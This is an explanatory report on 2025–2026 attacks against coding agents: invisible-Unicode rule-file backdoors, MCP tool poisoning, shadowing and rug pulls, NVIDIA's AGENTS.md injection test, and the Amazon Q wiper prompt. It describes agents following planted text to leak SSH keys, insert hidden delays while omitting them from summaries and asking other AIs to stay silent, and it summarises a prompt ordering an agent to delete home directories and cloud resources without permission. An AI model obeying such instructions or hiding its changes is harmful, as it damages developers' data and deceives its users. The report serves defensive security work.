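# Attacks on coding agents through poisoned extensions, rule files and tool servers, 2025 to 2026

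## How instructions reach a coding agent through its tools

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code on a developer's behalf. Well-known examples include Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The developer types a request, such as fixing a login bug. The model outputs a request to open a file or run the tests, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The agent normally runs with the developer's own permissions on the machine. One successful attack on an agent can therefore do as much damage as an attacker who controls the developer's computer, according to Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a guide for developer teams.

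Coding agents also take instructions and tools from other people, through editor extensions, text files in the project and outside programs. Attackers have used all three since 2025. In July 2025, for instance, Amazon shipped a release of its Amazon Q Developer extension that contained an attacker's destructive prompt. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or files they obtain from someone they trust. It was also a prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

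### One stream of text

A language model has a single input, a long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so any information the program gives the model has to be in that sequence. *Explore the context window*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, traces a representative session. Before the developer types anything, the sequence already contains seven blocks of text: Anthropic's system instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions, facts about the machine, the names of available tools, one-line descriptions of skills, and two files of standing instructions, one personal and one for the project. Together they take up about 7,850 tokens, compared with 45 for the developer's request. The developer sees none of these blocks on screen, and when the agent later opens a source file of 2,400 tokens, the developer sees only one line reporting that it did.

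The program labels the pieces, and model makers train their models to give some sources more weight than others. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the ranking of sources is a learned tendency that can fail. The labels also don't always match who wrote the text. Anthropic says Claude Code delivers the project's instruction file "as a user message immediately after the system prompt", so text that a stranger may have written arrives in the same form as the developer's own.

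AGENTS.md is an open format for these instruction files. According to its website, when instructions conflict, the file closest to the edited code takes priority over more distant ones, and the user's explicit request takes priority over everything. But the format is plain text with no required fields, so this convention works only as far as the model follows it. Anthropic lists several safeguards against prompt injection and concedes that no system is completely immune. Researchers have since measured how often agents obey planted text.

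### The channels

Claude Code has a "bare" mode, which Anthropic describes as starting without hooks, skills, plugins, tool servers, saved notes or the CLAUDE.md instruction file. This list roughly covers what Claude Code otherwise loads automatically. Instructions can also reach an agent through editor extensions and software packages, both of which are older than coding agents.

An extension is an add-on for a code editor, written by its publisher. The editor often downloads new versions from a marketplace automatically. An extension runs as ordinary code once the editor activates it, and some contain an entire coding agent, including its system instructions. The user sees a name, an icon and perhaps a version number, and these may barely change when an update replaces all the code and any instructions.

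A rule file is a text file, such as .cursorrules, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads as standing instructions. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to its website. The project's maintainers and anyone whose contributions they accept write the file, and every copy of the project includes it. Claude Code reads the top-level file when a session starts and files in subfolders when it works in those subfolders. Agents will also try to run test commands listed in the file, so even a rule file with no malicious content can cause commands to run. The file's contents aren't shown on screen when it loads, though for some rules the user sees a one-line notice that a file has loaded. Opening the file may not reveal everything in it, because text can include zero-width characters, which are Unicode characters that programs read but that take up no visible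 space on screen.

A tool server is a program, which anyone can write, that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. Developers add servers to their personal settings, or a project includes its own in a configuration file. The server supplies text to the model in the tool description, which covers what a tool does and when to use it, and in the results of each call. By default, Claude Code loads only the tools' names at the start and fetches full descriptions when a task needs them, without showing either to the user. A server is also a running program, and Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) describes an attack in which it starts as an ordinary process with the user's full rights before the model has called any tool.

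The barrier is the trust prompt, in which an editor or agent asks the user to trust a project folder before loading its settings. Until the user agrees, Gemini CLI connects to no tool servers and ignores the project's environment files and custom commands, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Some prompts tell the user more than others. When Adversa AI, a security firm, compared four agents in May 2026, Gemini CLI listed the servers about to start, Cursor's command-line agent warned about servers without listing them, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI asked only about the folder in general. All four had "yes" as the default answer. Anthropic documents a separate approval prompt for a project's servers, but Adversa AI's test project included settings that approved its own server. Anthropic declined the report on the ground that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration,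 a coherent position that relies heavily on a single keypress.

Skills are a newer way to give an agent instructions. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* dates the open standard for skills to late 2025. Skill authors share their work on public marketplaces. At startup, the model gets a one-line description of each skill, which isn't shown on screen. It gets the full instructions only when it or the user picks that skill. ThreatDown, which sells protection against malicious skills, reports that in early 2026 some of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, were malware.

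A hook is a command that an agent, editor or package manager runs automatically at a set moment, without the model deciding to. In Claude Code, that moment can be the start of a session, or just before or after the model uses a tool. Users can write their own hooks, but a repository can also contain them. Anthropic advises teams to commit a settings file so that everyone who copies the project gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Hooks run with the user's full permissions, usually silently. Claude Code does not run them until the user accepts the trust prompt. In unattended sessions, such as those that automated build systems run, Anthropic notes that the prompt never appears and Claude Code treats the folder as trusted. A hook can also return text that goes straight into the model's input, so it can give the model instructions as well as run code.

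The last channel is the package with an install script, which is code that runs automatically when the package is installed. Developers get packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The package's author writes the install script, or someone who has taken over the author's account does. Packages pull in other packages, so a developer who asks for one may run scripts from dozens they never chose. The screen usually shows only a few lines of progress messages, which the developer may not read if the agent did the installing.

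### Code, persuasion, and code that recruits the agent

Attacks on coding agents work in different ways and call for different defences, though press reports often put them all under one label. In an invented example, Mara maintains a small program that prints tide times for a harbour, and an attacker wants the line "Drink more tea" to appear at the top of the project's README file.

Ordinary malicious code can change a file without involving the model. Mara connects a tool server that looks up tides, and when the server starts, a few lines of its code open the README and write the line. This would happen even if her agent were idle or refused every bad instruction. The only protection is the old precaution of not running the program, or of running it where it cannot reach the file.

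Suppose instead that the server's code is clean, but its tool description includes a sentence instructing the model to add the tea line before each lookup. When Mara asks for tomorrow's high water, the model reads that sentence and may comply, ignore it or warn her. The program may also require her permission before any edit. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and the permissions allow the edit. A scanner that looks for dangerous code is unlikely to detect the attack, because the harmful part is a sentence of English.

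The two can also work together. Mara's project depends on a date library. When the library runs, it can write the tea instruction into AGENTS.md instead of the README, for her agent to read there. It can also add a hook to her agent's settings, or start the agent already on her machine with a prompt of its own. The planted instruction and the prompt work only if the model follows them, which the hook does not require.

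NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of planted text by the chip maker's red team (in-house attackers). The test used a toy program that prints a greeting and depends on a library the team wrote. The library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. When a developer asked Codex to change the greeting, the agent followed the file's instructions to insert a five-minute delay, leave the delay out of its summary, and add a comment asking other AI systems not to mention it either. The greeting is unchanged in the resulting program, as NVIDIA prints it. By convention, the user's explicit request overrides everything else, but the agent instead followed a file that had not existed when the project was set up. This single staged scenario shows that the attack worked, but not how often it would.

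NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that it adds no significant risk beyond that of a malicious dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment when it went public, on 20 April 2026 according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026). An attacker whose code already runs on Mara's machine can write to the README directly. Going through the agent mainly helps disguise the change, which appears as the agent's work, made at Mara's request and with an innocent summary. It may also make the attack last longer, since planted instructions can remain after the software that wrote them is gone, a point ThreatDown makes about the files in which agents keep their notes.

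### From a published file to a victim

An attack is "in the wild" if someone found it in a public channel or on a victim's machine and researchers had not planted it as a demonstration, which would make it a proof of concept. NVIDIA's library had an ordinary GitHub address, but it is a proof of concept because the red team wrote it for a test.

"In the wild" still leaves open how far an attack got. There are four levels, and reports of attacks easily slide from one to the next:

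- **Published:** the poisoned file or program is somewhere that other people can get it.
- **Loaded:** an agent has taken the text into its input, or a machine has started the code.
- **Obeyed:** the model has acted on the text.
- **Harmed:** somebody has lost data, secrets, money or working time.

In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Lynch (2025) says that any attack on an AI system requires the attacker's data to reach the model and a downstream effect for that data to trigger. A download count establishes neither, since people download things they never open and automated scanners download nearly everything. Evidence that the agent loaded the data is better, but it doesn't establish the second condition, because a model can process an instruction without following it.

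Even if the model decides to follow a malicious instruction, a check may stop the action before it takes effect. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves sensitive commands. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews these commands instead. NVIDIA warns that users who are asked for approval get into the habit of approving risky actions without reviewing them. Ordinary malicious code can do harm once it is loaded, without the model having to obey an instruction.

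### Four questions for each case

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare with the same four questions put to each:

1. By which channel did the attack arrive?
2. Did text or ordinary code do the harm?
3. Did an agent obey, and did anyone suffer for it?
4. What evidence is there of intent?

These questions have short answers for NVIDIA's test. Code in a package planted text, the agent obeyed it, and nobody was harmed. NVIDIA's researchers also explained what they were doing. Real attackers seldom do, so answering the fourth question usually requires indirect evidence.

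Some attackers explain their intent, to a journalist or in the code itself. These statements are useful but easy to fake, and a person facing prosecution has good reason to call an attack a warning. It is harder to misrepresent what the payload does. Code that copies passwords to a remote server was meant to steal them, whatever its author claims later. Prompts show intent unusually clearly because the attacker has to tell the model in plain language what to do, though someone who writes a prompt ordering destruction may have expected it to fail.

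Targeting also helps show what an attacker wanted, as when a program runs only on the machines of one company's staff or only where it finds a cryptocurrency wallet. Some checks reveal less about motive. The one in NVIDIA's library kept the payload from running in ordinary development environments, and a criminal might include the same check simply to avoid notice.

Functions that the attacker wrote and then disabled are the most ambiguous evidence. The attacker may have disabled a deletion routine out of restraint, because the attack was a rehearsal, or because the routine was unfinished, and the code alone rarely shows which. Comparing earlier and later versions of the program sometimes helps, if the attacker later enabled the routine.

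## March to June 2025: researchers hide instructions in rule files and tool descriptions

On 18 March 2025 Pillar Security, an AI security company, published the "Rules File Backdoor", an attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot that hides instructions in a rule file. Two weeks later another company, Invariant Labs, showed that an attacker could do much the same with a tool description. Both attacks were demonstrations, and neither company reported a victim. The first known campaign to hide text in rule files came more than a year later.

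### The Rules File Backdoor

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how Pillar's researchers carried out the attack. They wrote a rule file that looked like ordinary advice on building web pages. Its visible text was an instruction to follow HTML5 best practices, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. The file also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a researcher asked Cursor's agent to "Create a simple HTML only page", it wrote the page and added a line that loads a script from a site the attacker controlled. Its reply to the user didn't mention the line. Anyone who opened the page in a browser would have run whatever code that site supplied.

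The invisible text described the script as a security measure that company policy required, so that the model would be less likely to treat the request for it as suspicious. The text also included an order not to mention the change. Pillar recorded the same result with Copilot.

Pillar demonstrated only one request in two products, and Karliner does not say how many attempts were made or how many succeeded. He lists other things a poisoned rule file could ask for, such as weak encryption, flawed login checks, or code that leaks passwords, but does not report testing any of them. How a file might spread (through forums, starter templates, or contributions to popular projects) is also mostly conjecture. Pillar did confirm that in March 2025 the hidden characters did not show up on the GitHub page where a project's maintainers review proposed changes.

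### How text can be present and invisible

Unicode, the standard for text on computers, gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write it as "U+" followed by that number in base 16, so a capital H is U+0048. To display a file, an editor looks up a shape for each code point and draws it. Some code points have no shape by design, including several families that can be used to hide instructions.

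The zero-width space (U+200B), non-joiner (U+200C) and joiner (U+200D) control line breaks and joins between neighbouring characters. Some Indic scripts and many emojis need joiners. None of these characters stands for a letter, so anyone writing a message with them has to invent a code.

Direction marks, or bidirectional characters, exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. They change the order in which visible characters appear on screen, and contain no message either. A program still reads the characters in their stored order. *What's new and improved in Visual Studio Code 1.62* (2021) shows a line of code that transfers money, where two of these marks (U+202E and U+202C) can make the numbers look different from the ones the computer will use.

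Tag characters are much better suited to hiding sentences. They occupy U+E0000 to U+E007F and mirror the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so each letter has an invisible counterpart whose code point is higher by E0000. Unicode's designers meant them for labelling the language of a text, and today they help encode the flags of regions such as Scotland. The security researcher Riley Goodside first showed on 11 January 2024 that these characters could carry a prompt injection, according to Cisco's *understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection*. He pasted invisible text into ChatGPT along with some visible text, and the invisible text made it produce an image.

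The table shows two ways to hide the greeting "Hi" in a rule file, after the full stop in "Use two spaces." The last column uses a code in which the zero-width space stands for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1.

| Letter | Ordinary character | Tag character | In binary | Binary in zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | U+0048 | U+E0048 | 01001000 | U+200B U+200C U+200B U+200B U+200C U+200B U+200B U+200B |
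| i | U+0069 | U+E0069 | 01101001 | U+200B U+200C U+200C U+200B U+200C U+200B U+200B U+200C |

The visible sentence has 15 characters. The file has 17 characters with the greeting in tag characters, and 31 with the binary code. All three versions look the same on a screen that does not mark hidden characters.

Under the Unicode standard, software that doesn't support tag characters should display nothing for them and leave the neighbouring characters alone, according to a passage quoted in *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on Embrace The Red, the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger. But a language model doesn't read text from the screen. The agent passes the file's code points to a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and doesn't need a character to have a visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test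 in which researchers fed invisible characters one at a time to a range of tokenizers, including those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Only the tokenizer of one small model, t5-small, dropped any of them, and it dropped six. The 256 variation selectors, which adjust the look of the preceding character, also reach the model. Tokenizers typically turn each one into a fixed block of several tokens, according to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025).

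A model can receive these tokens without interpreting them. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that many models interpret tag characters directly as instructions, and Rehberger guesses that their training data contained such characters. If the attacker uses a binary code instead, they may have to explain it in the prompt or have the model run a small program to decode it.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic obey invisible instructions. Each model answered trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. Graves varied the hiding method, the hints about it in the system prompt, and whether the model could run Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. With no hint and no Python, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. With Python and a hint, the highest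 rates were 98 to 100%. The results also depended on how the instruction was hidden. GPT-5.2, with Python and a hint, obeyed about 70% of the instructions in binary code and almost none of those in tag characters, whereas Claude Opus 4 obeyed every one in tag characters.

Graves's figures measure how often models followed the hidden text, so a model that detected the text but didn't follow it gets the same score as one that never detected it. The figures don't contradict Pillar's result, even though the rates without hints look low, because the tests differed. Graves hid a two-word command inside a trivia question. Pillar put a longer, persuasive text in a file that agents treat as standing instructions, and tested different products a year earlier. Coding agents can also normally run code, and whoever writes a rule file can add a hint, though a human reader might find it odd.

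The demonstration's hidden text was probably written in tag characters. Karliner mentions joiners and direction marks as the hiding method, but neither can spell out words on its own. His references are to pages about tag characters, and the reference list contains a prank written in them, an invisible instruction to print 20 evil emojis and add a joke about getting hacked.

### The vendors' answers

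Pillar told Cursor about the attack on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that its users were responsible for the risk. After Pillar sent more detail, Cursor said again on 8 March that the vulnerability was not on its side. Pillar told GitHub about the attack on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. These dates and replies come from Pillar's account.

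GitHub's answer is about the code that the agent writes, and for that code it is partly convincing. Pillar's technique hid the instruction, but the extra script appeared in plain text in a short web page, so a developer who read the page would have had a fair chance of spotting it. That chance shrinks when the agent changes thirty files at once and its summary leaves out the malicious line. Karliner also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust what a computer recommends.

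Cursor's answer is harder to defend if it means that users should check their rule files. Even a developer who read Pillar's file line by line on GitHub in March 2025 would have seen only a sentence about HTML5 and approved it.

An incident at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows the limits of reviewing code by eye. A contributor replaced an ordinary letter with a Unicode lookalike in a proposed change, and no human reviewer or automated check noticed, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. Unlike hidden instructions, a lookalike letter is visible, yet experienced reviewers still missed it. The curl team responded by adding a program that scans every file in the project. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the episode in *detecting malicious unicode* on 16 May 2025, and GitHub told him the same day that it was working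 on a fix.

GitHub (2025) had already announced on 1 May that its website would display a warning on any file containing hidden Unicode text, which can cause code to be read differently from how it looks, "especially by AI". The announcement refers readers to Pillar's research and recommends opening such files in an editor that reveals the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, which has highlighted invisible characters since its *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) release. GitHub's website had flagged direction marks since October 2021 (GitHub, *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, 2021). Tools for revealing hidden characters had therefore existed for more than three years when GitHub told Pillar that review was up to the user.

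The new warning helps people who look at the file on GitHub's website, but not a developer who downloads the project and starts an agent in it. To protect that developer, the agent's maker can remove invisible characters before the model receives them. Many makers already remove tag characters, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. The post reports that Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent, still followed invisible instructions in 2025, and that such instructions can invoke tools. Removing every invisible character would damage text in some scripts and break many emojis, so Graves suggests filtering only the patterns that hidden messages use.

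It is reasonable to hold users responsible for approving what they can see, but vendors make the editors, websites and agents that determine what is visible.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), dated 1 April, appears to be the first public demonstration. Its researchers wrote a tool server with a single tool, whose code only adds two numbers. But the tool's description also contained instructions for the model to first read the file where Cursor keeps the settings of its tool servers, often with their passwords, and the user's private SSH key, which gives whoever holds it access to other machines. The model was then supposed to pass the contents of both files to the tool in an extra field called "sidenote" and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic.

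When the researchers used the tool in Cursor, the agent read the files and passed them on. Cursor asked for confirmation before calling the tool, but the dialog didn't show the key, even when expanded. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of Invariant's two authors, adds in *mcp tool poisoning* (2025) that Cursor displayed the tool without its description. Invariant therefore didn't need invisible characters and could write the instruction in plain English, in a description the user had no reason to look at.

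Hiding instructions in a tool description gains an attacker more when the server runs remotely. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that tool servers usually run on the user's own computer. A malicious server there can read the SSH key without the agent's help. A server on someone else's machine has no direct access to the user's files, but an attacker can use its tool description to get the agent to fetch them.

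In Invariant's second experiment, the attack worked without a call to the malicious tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a legitimate email server and to their adding server, whose description they had changed to include a claim that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. Cursor sent the messages to that address even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant calls this shadowing. It works because the program gives the model the descriptions from every connected server together, and the model may apply a sentence from one description to another server's tools.

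### A description that changes after approval

Even if the user reads a tool's description before approving the server, the attacker can change it afterwards. Invariant calls this a rug pull and demonstrated it on 7 April in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent was connected to an honest server, which let it read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious one that offered a random fact of the day. On its first launch, the malicious server supplied a harmless description, and the user approved it. On the second launch, it supplied a new description with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier chats. Some clients (the programs that connect to tool servers, such as Cursor) showed the user a tool's description at the start but did not notify them when it changed.

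Cursor followed the instructions and leaked the message history of the researchers' test account. The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the text in the dialog looked like just "Hi". A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats past the right edge, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The dialog also showed the recipient's number, which was wrong, but people who choose contacts by name seldom know their numbers.

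Two days later Invariant added a version of the attack that needs no malicious server, only a WhatsApp message from the attacker to the user. The earlier wording failed, and the attack worked only after the researchers disguised the message as the end of a genuine record in the list of chats. They suspect that models give text in a tool's results less authority than text in its description. If so, poisoned descriptions would generally work better for attackers than poisoned results, but one success after some adjustment is weak evidence for that.

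Later that month Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described another way to delay an attack. The tool description stays the same but contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could also choose a trigger that looks like a password or an internal project name, to collect mainly valuable conversations.

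Invariant recommends that clients show the full description and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A client could then refuse a description that differs from the approved one. This would stop a rug pull, but not the trigger phrase, which is present from the start. Willison also wants clients to alert users to changes. The MCP specification states only that a human "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls, and he suggests treating "SHOULD" as "MUST". Confirmation gives little protection, however, if the dialog hides what the user is confirming.

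Showing users a tool's description does not protect them from instructions they cannot see. Embrace The Red's *MCP* demonstrated this the same spring by combining the two techniques. Rehberger wrote a tool that returns a message of the day and put an instruction in invisible tag characters in its description. The description looked normal in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop program. When he asked for the message of the day, Claude followed the hidden instruction and called a different tool first. Claude asked for permission before calling tools from outside servers, which limits the harm, but not before using Anthropic's built-in tools, such as search.

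Rehberger had told Anthropic more than 14 months earlier that Claude followed instructions in tag characters, and Anthropic had not considered this a security vulnerability. He also reported the new combination, but by the time he published, Anthropic had told him only that it could reproduce the behaviour. Some of the MCP server scanners available at the time did not detect this combination.

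## July 2025: a destructive prompt shipped in the Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025, a few months after the researchers' demonstrations, an outsider put a destructive prompt into the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. Amazon shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. It instructed a coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a mistake in the surrounding code kept it from reaching an agent. Even so, in December Fortune (2025) called the breach perhaps the year's most eye-opening security incident involving AI coding tools.

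The public first learned of the incident on 23 July from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, then reconstructed the events from public GitHub logs in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, published two bulletins and rewrote the main one at least twice within two days. Where accounts conflict, AWS's later wording is usually the best guide because only AWS could inspect its own build systems, though it also had the most reason to downplay the incident.

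### How the attacker got in

Amazon develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. Maintainers normally review the request before merging it. The attacker told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received "admin credentials on a silver platter" (quoted on Bargury's blog, mbgsec, 2025). Some early commentators concluded that Amazon had simply accepted the malicious change. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, described it as a hacker's pull request that "got merged".

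AWS later gave a different account, which also explains what the attacker said. The project used CodeBuild, an AWS service that automatically builds and tests software, including changes that strangers propose in pull requests. CodeBuild needs an access token for the repository, which works like a password. AWS (2025) explains that code in a pull request could read this token from the build machine's memory during a build. The attacker therefore didn't need a maintainer to approve anything.

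According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a pull request to obtain an access token that was "inappropriately scoped". The attacker could use it to commit changes (save them to the repository) directly, which a token limited to reading public code would not have allowed. Amazon's release process then included the malicious commit automatically.

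The pull request has not been found. Bargury searched the repository's logs for June and found no activity by lkmanka58, the account that made the malicious commits in July. In a follow-up, mbgsec adds that no pull requests were deleted that month. The attacker may have used another account. They may also have withdrawn the incriminating code after the automatic build ran, a technique that the technology site The Stack describes. AWS has not said when the theft took place.

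AWS found that the attacker had taken the access token for two repositories, one for the extension and one for a software kit for Microsoft's .NET platform. Bargury told The Stack that the weakness had affected more repositories than those two, and that AWS probably just hadn't found signs of a break-in elsewhere. He asked AWS what permissions the token gave, how long the repositories had been vulnerable and how it had searched for misuse. The bulletins leave most of these questions unanswered. In January 2026 AWS acknowledged in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) a different CodeBuild configuration mistake in four more of its repositories. That mistake could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions.

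The break-in did not depend on AI. Matt Moore, co-founder of the security company Chainguard, described it to The Stack as a credential leak that somebody used for a supply-chain attack, with AI as the bait.

### From the first commit to the repair

Bargury's timeline gives the times below, apart from the last, which comes from AWS's bulletin. All are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 posts a complaint in the repository, calling Amazon Q deceptive |
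| 13 July, 19:26 | Another account adds a harmless backup copy of one of the extension's source files |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An Amazon automation account creates a tag, a label for one version of the files, named "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the destructive prompt into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 adds a downloader to the script that packages the extension |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
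| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon's developers remove the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its bulletin (the evening of 23 July in Seattle) |

The attacker split the malicious change into two parts. The prompt was only in the backup file under the "stability" tag, so a developer reading the project's main code would not have seen it. The main code contained the downloader, which fetched the backup file during packaging and replaced the genuine source file with it. The downloader did this only when Amazon built a public release, which kept the prompt out of test builds. Its commit had the same description and date as a genuine commit from the other account.

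Bargury thinks a sophisticated attacker did this, after studying the build scripts and waiting for a Sunday. He could not establish who made the automation account create the tag. He also could not establish whether the owner of the other account was an innocent developer whose work served as cover, and that possibility is reason enough not to treat the owner as a suspect.

The GitHub date of 19 July for the repair is much more credible than the later dates in some press reports. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, writes that Amazon started investigating on 23 July, after security researchers contacted it, and released 1.85.0 the next day. But the first version of AWS's bulletin, from the evening of 23 July, already described 1.85 as released. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*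 also reports that AWS changed its guidelines for managing contributions on 18 July, the day its developers removed the downloader. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* gives 19 July as the date of the bulletin, which AWS dates to 23 July.

### What the code was meant to do

The added code ran when the extension started in the editor. It was meant to launch Amazon Q's command-line agent, a separate program, and give it the attacker's prompt. If the call had worked, two options it set would have let the agent use all its tools without asking for permission and run without any exchange with the user.

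The prompt instructed the agent to return the computer "to a near-factory state". The agent was to start with the user's home directory, skip hidden folders, keep going until it had finished and record its deletions in a log file. It was then to look for AWS accounts configured on the machine and use them to shut down servers, delete stored files and remove user accounts. The prompt suggested consulting Amazon's documentation if the agent ran into problems.

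A conventional wiper (malware that destroys data) contains code for each of these steps. This attacker instead wrote a paragraph of instructions in English and left the details to the agent, which could have found out what each victim had and chosen suitable commands. Ordinary code had to start the agent, but most of the destruction would have depended on the model following those instructions.

The damage could have extended beyond the developer's laptop. Developers often keep credentials for their employer's cloud accounts on their own machines, and the agent could have deleted whatever those credentials allowed, including company servers that a backup of the laptop would not restore.

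### Why it failed

AWS described the failure differently in three versions of its bulletin. In the first, it wrote that somebody had "attempted" a modification and that end users were not affected. In the second, it acknowledged a malicious commit but called the code incorrectly formatted. In the final version, it conceded that the malicious code "was distributed with the extension" and attributed the code's failure to a syntax error.

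AWS gives a more exact account in its entry for CVE-2025-8217 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws. According to the entry, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the command-line agent. This resolves an apparent contradiction in the reporting, because the attacker's code ran on customers' computers but failed to start the agent. The Stack wrote that the faulty prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints", and Toulas mentions similar reports.

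Neither the bulletin nor the CVE entry specifies the error. A syntax error in the extension's source code would normally have stopped Amazon from building the extension, so the mistake was probably in the command the extension passed to the operating system, which nothing checks until it runs.

Quinn rejected AWS's assurance that no customer had suffered harm, pointing out that the agent would have recorded its deletions on the victim's own computer, where AWS could not look. He is right that AWS couldn't inspect its customers' machines, but its claim depends on its reading of the code. If the command could not work, it failed everywhere. Outsiders had some means of checking that reading. Bargury published his analysis of the commits, and journalists found an archived copy of version 1.84.0, according to Red Hot Cyber. 404 Media judged the actual risk to be low. None of these reports identifies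 anyone who lost data, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation in its assessment attached to the CVE entry.

Later summaries can wrongly suggest that the agent was deployed. Two steps in the incident's entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describe the agent as "deployed" with the malicious prompt. PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code* reproduces the entry. The attacker intended the agent to be deployed, but according to AWS this never happened.

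### Would the agent have obeyed?

Nobody appears to have published a test of this prompt on the Amazon Q agent of July 2025. Commentators mostly assumed the agent would obey. One expert told ReversingLabs that a correctly formatted prompt would probably have led to "a major disaster", with local files, cloud data and user accounts all gone. That fairly describes what the attacker asked for, but not necessarily what the model would have done.

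There are good reasons to think the agent might have followed the prompt. In the demonstrations by Pillar Security and Invariant Labs, the agent received the planted text alongside a competing request from the user. Here the attacker's prompt would have been the request, and no other instruction would have contradicted it. A computer's owner may also legitimately want to reset it, and the attacker had described the task as cleaning.

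The model could have refused the prompt at once or stopped after a few steps. Model makers train their models to be careful with destructive actions, and an order to delete a company's servers and user accounts along with somebody's home directory might well have triggered that caution. Even partial execution would have been serious, since the prompt put the home directory first.

The closest official evidence is from October 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to Johann Rehberger's findings that planted text could steer Amazon Q's editor plugins. AWS acknowledged that commands such as those for searching files could run without the user's confirmation. The attack required an open chat session and access to a malicious file. This shows that planted text could influence Amazon Q, but not that it could make Amazon Q wipe a computer. The unrelated flaw in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957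 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) doesn't show this either, because it let a project's configuration files run commands without any decision by the model.

The added code called the command-line agent but, as far as Bargury describes it, did not install it, so even a working version would not have harmed developers who used only the editor extension. Other attackers' malware did start agents on victims' machines the following month, so these obstacles did not rule out the approach.

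### How many people were exposed

Most reports put the extension's installations at almost a million. CyberInsider reported more than 950,000, and PC Gamer's *Hacker claims to have exposed Amazon's 'AI security theater'* used a similar number to describe nearly one million users as "potentially exposed". But the figure covers all versions of the extension and does not show how many users received 1.84.0.

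According to GitHub's timestamps, 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 and a half hours, from Thursday evening to early Saturday. CyberInsider gives the period as at least 48 hours, and Quinn as roughly two days. If Amazon updated the editor's marketplace at about the same times as GitHub, only people who installed the extension in that window, or whose editor updated it automatically then, received the bad version. That could still be many people, because the window included all of Friday, a working day. CyberInsider reports "thousands" of downloads without giving a source, and AWS has published no count.

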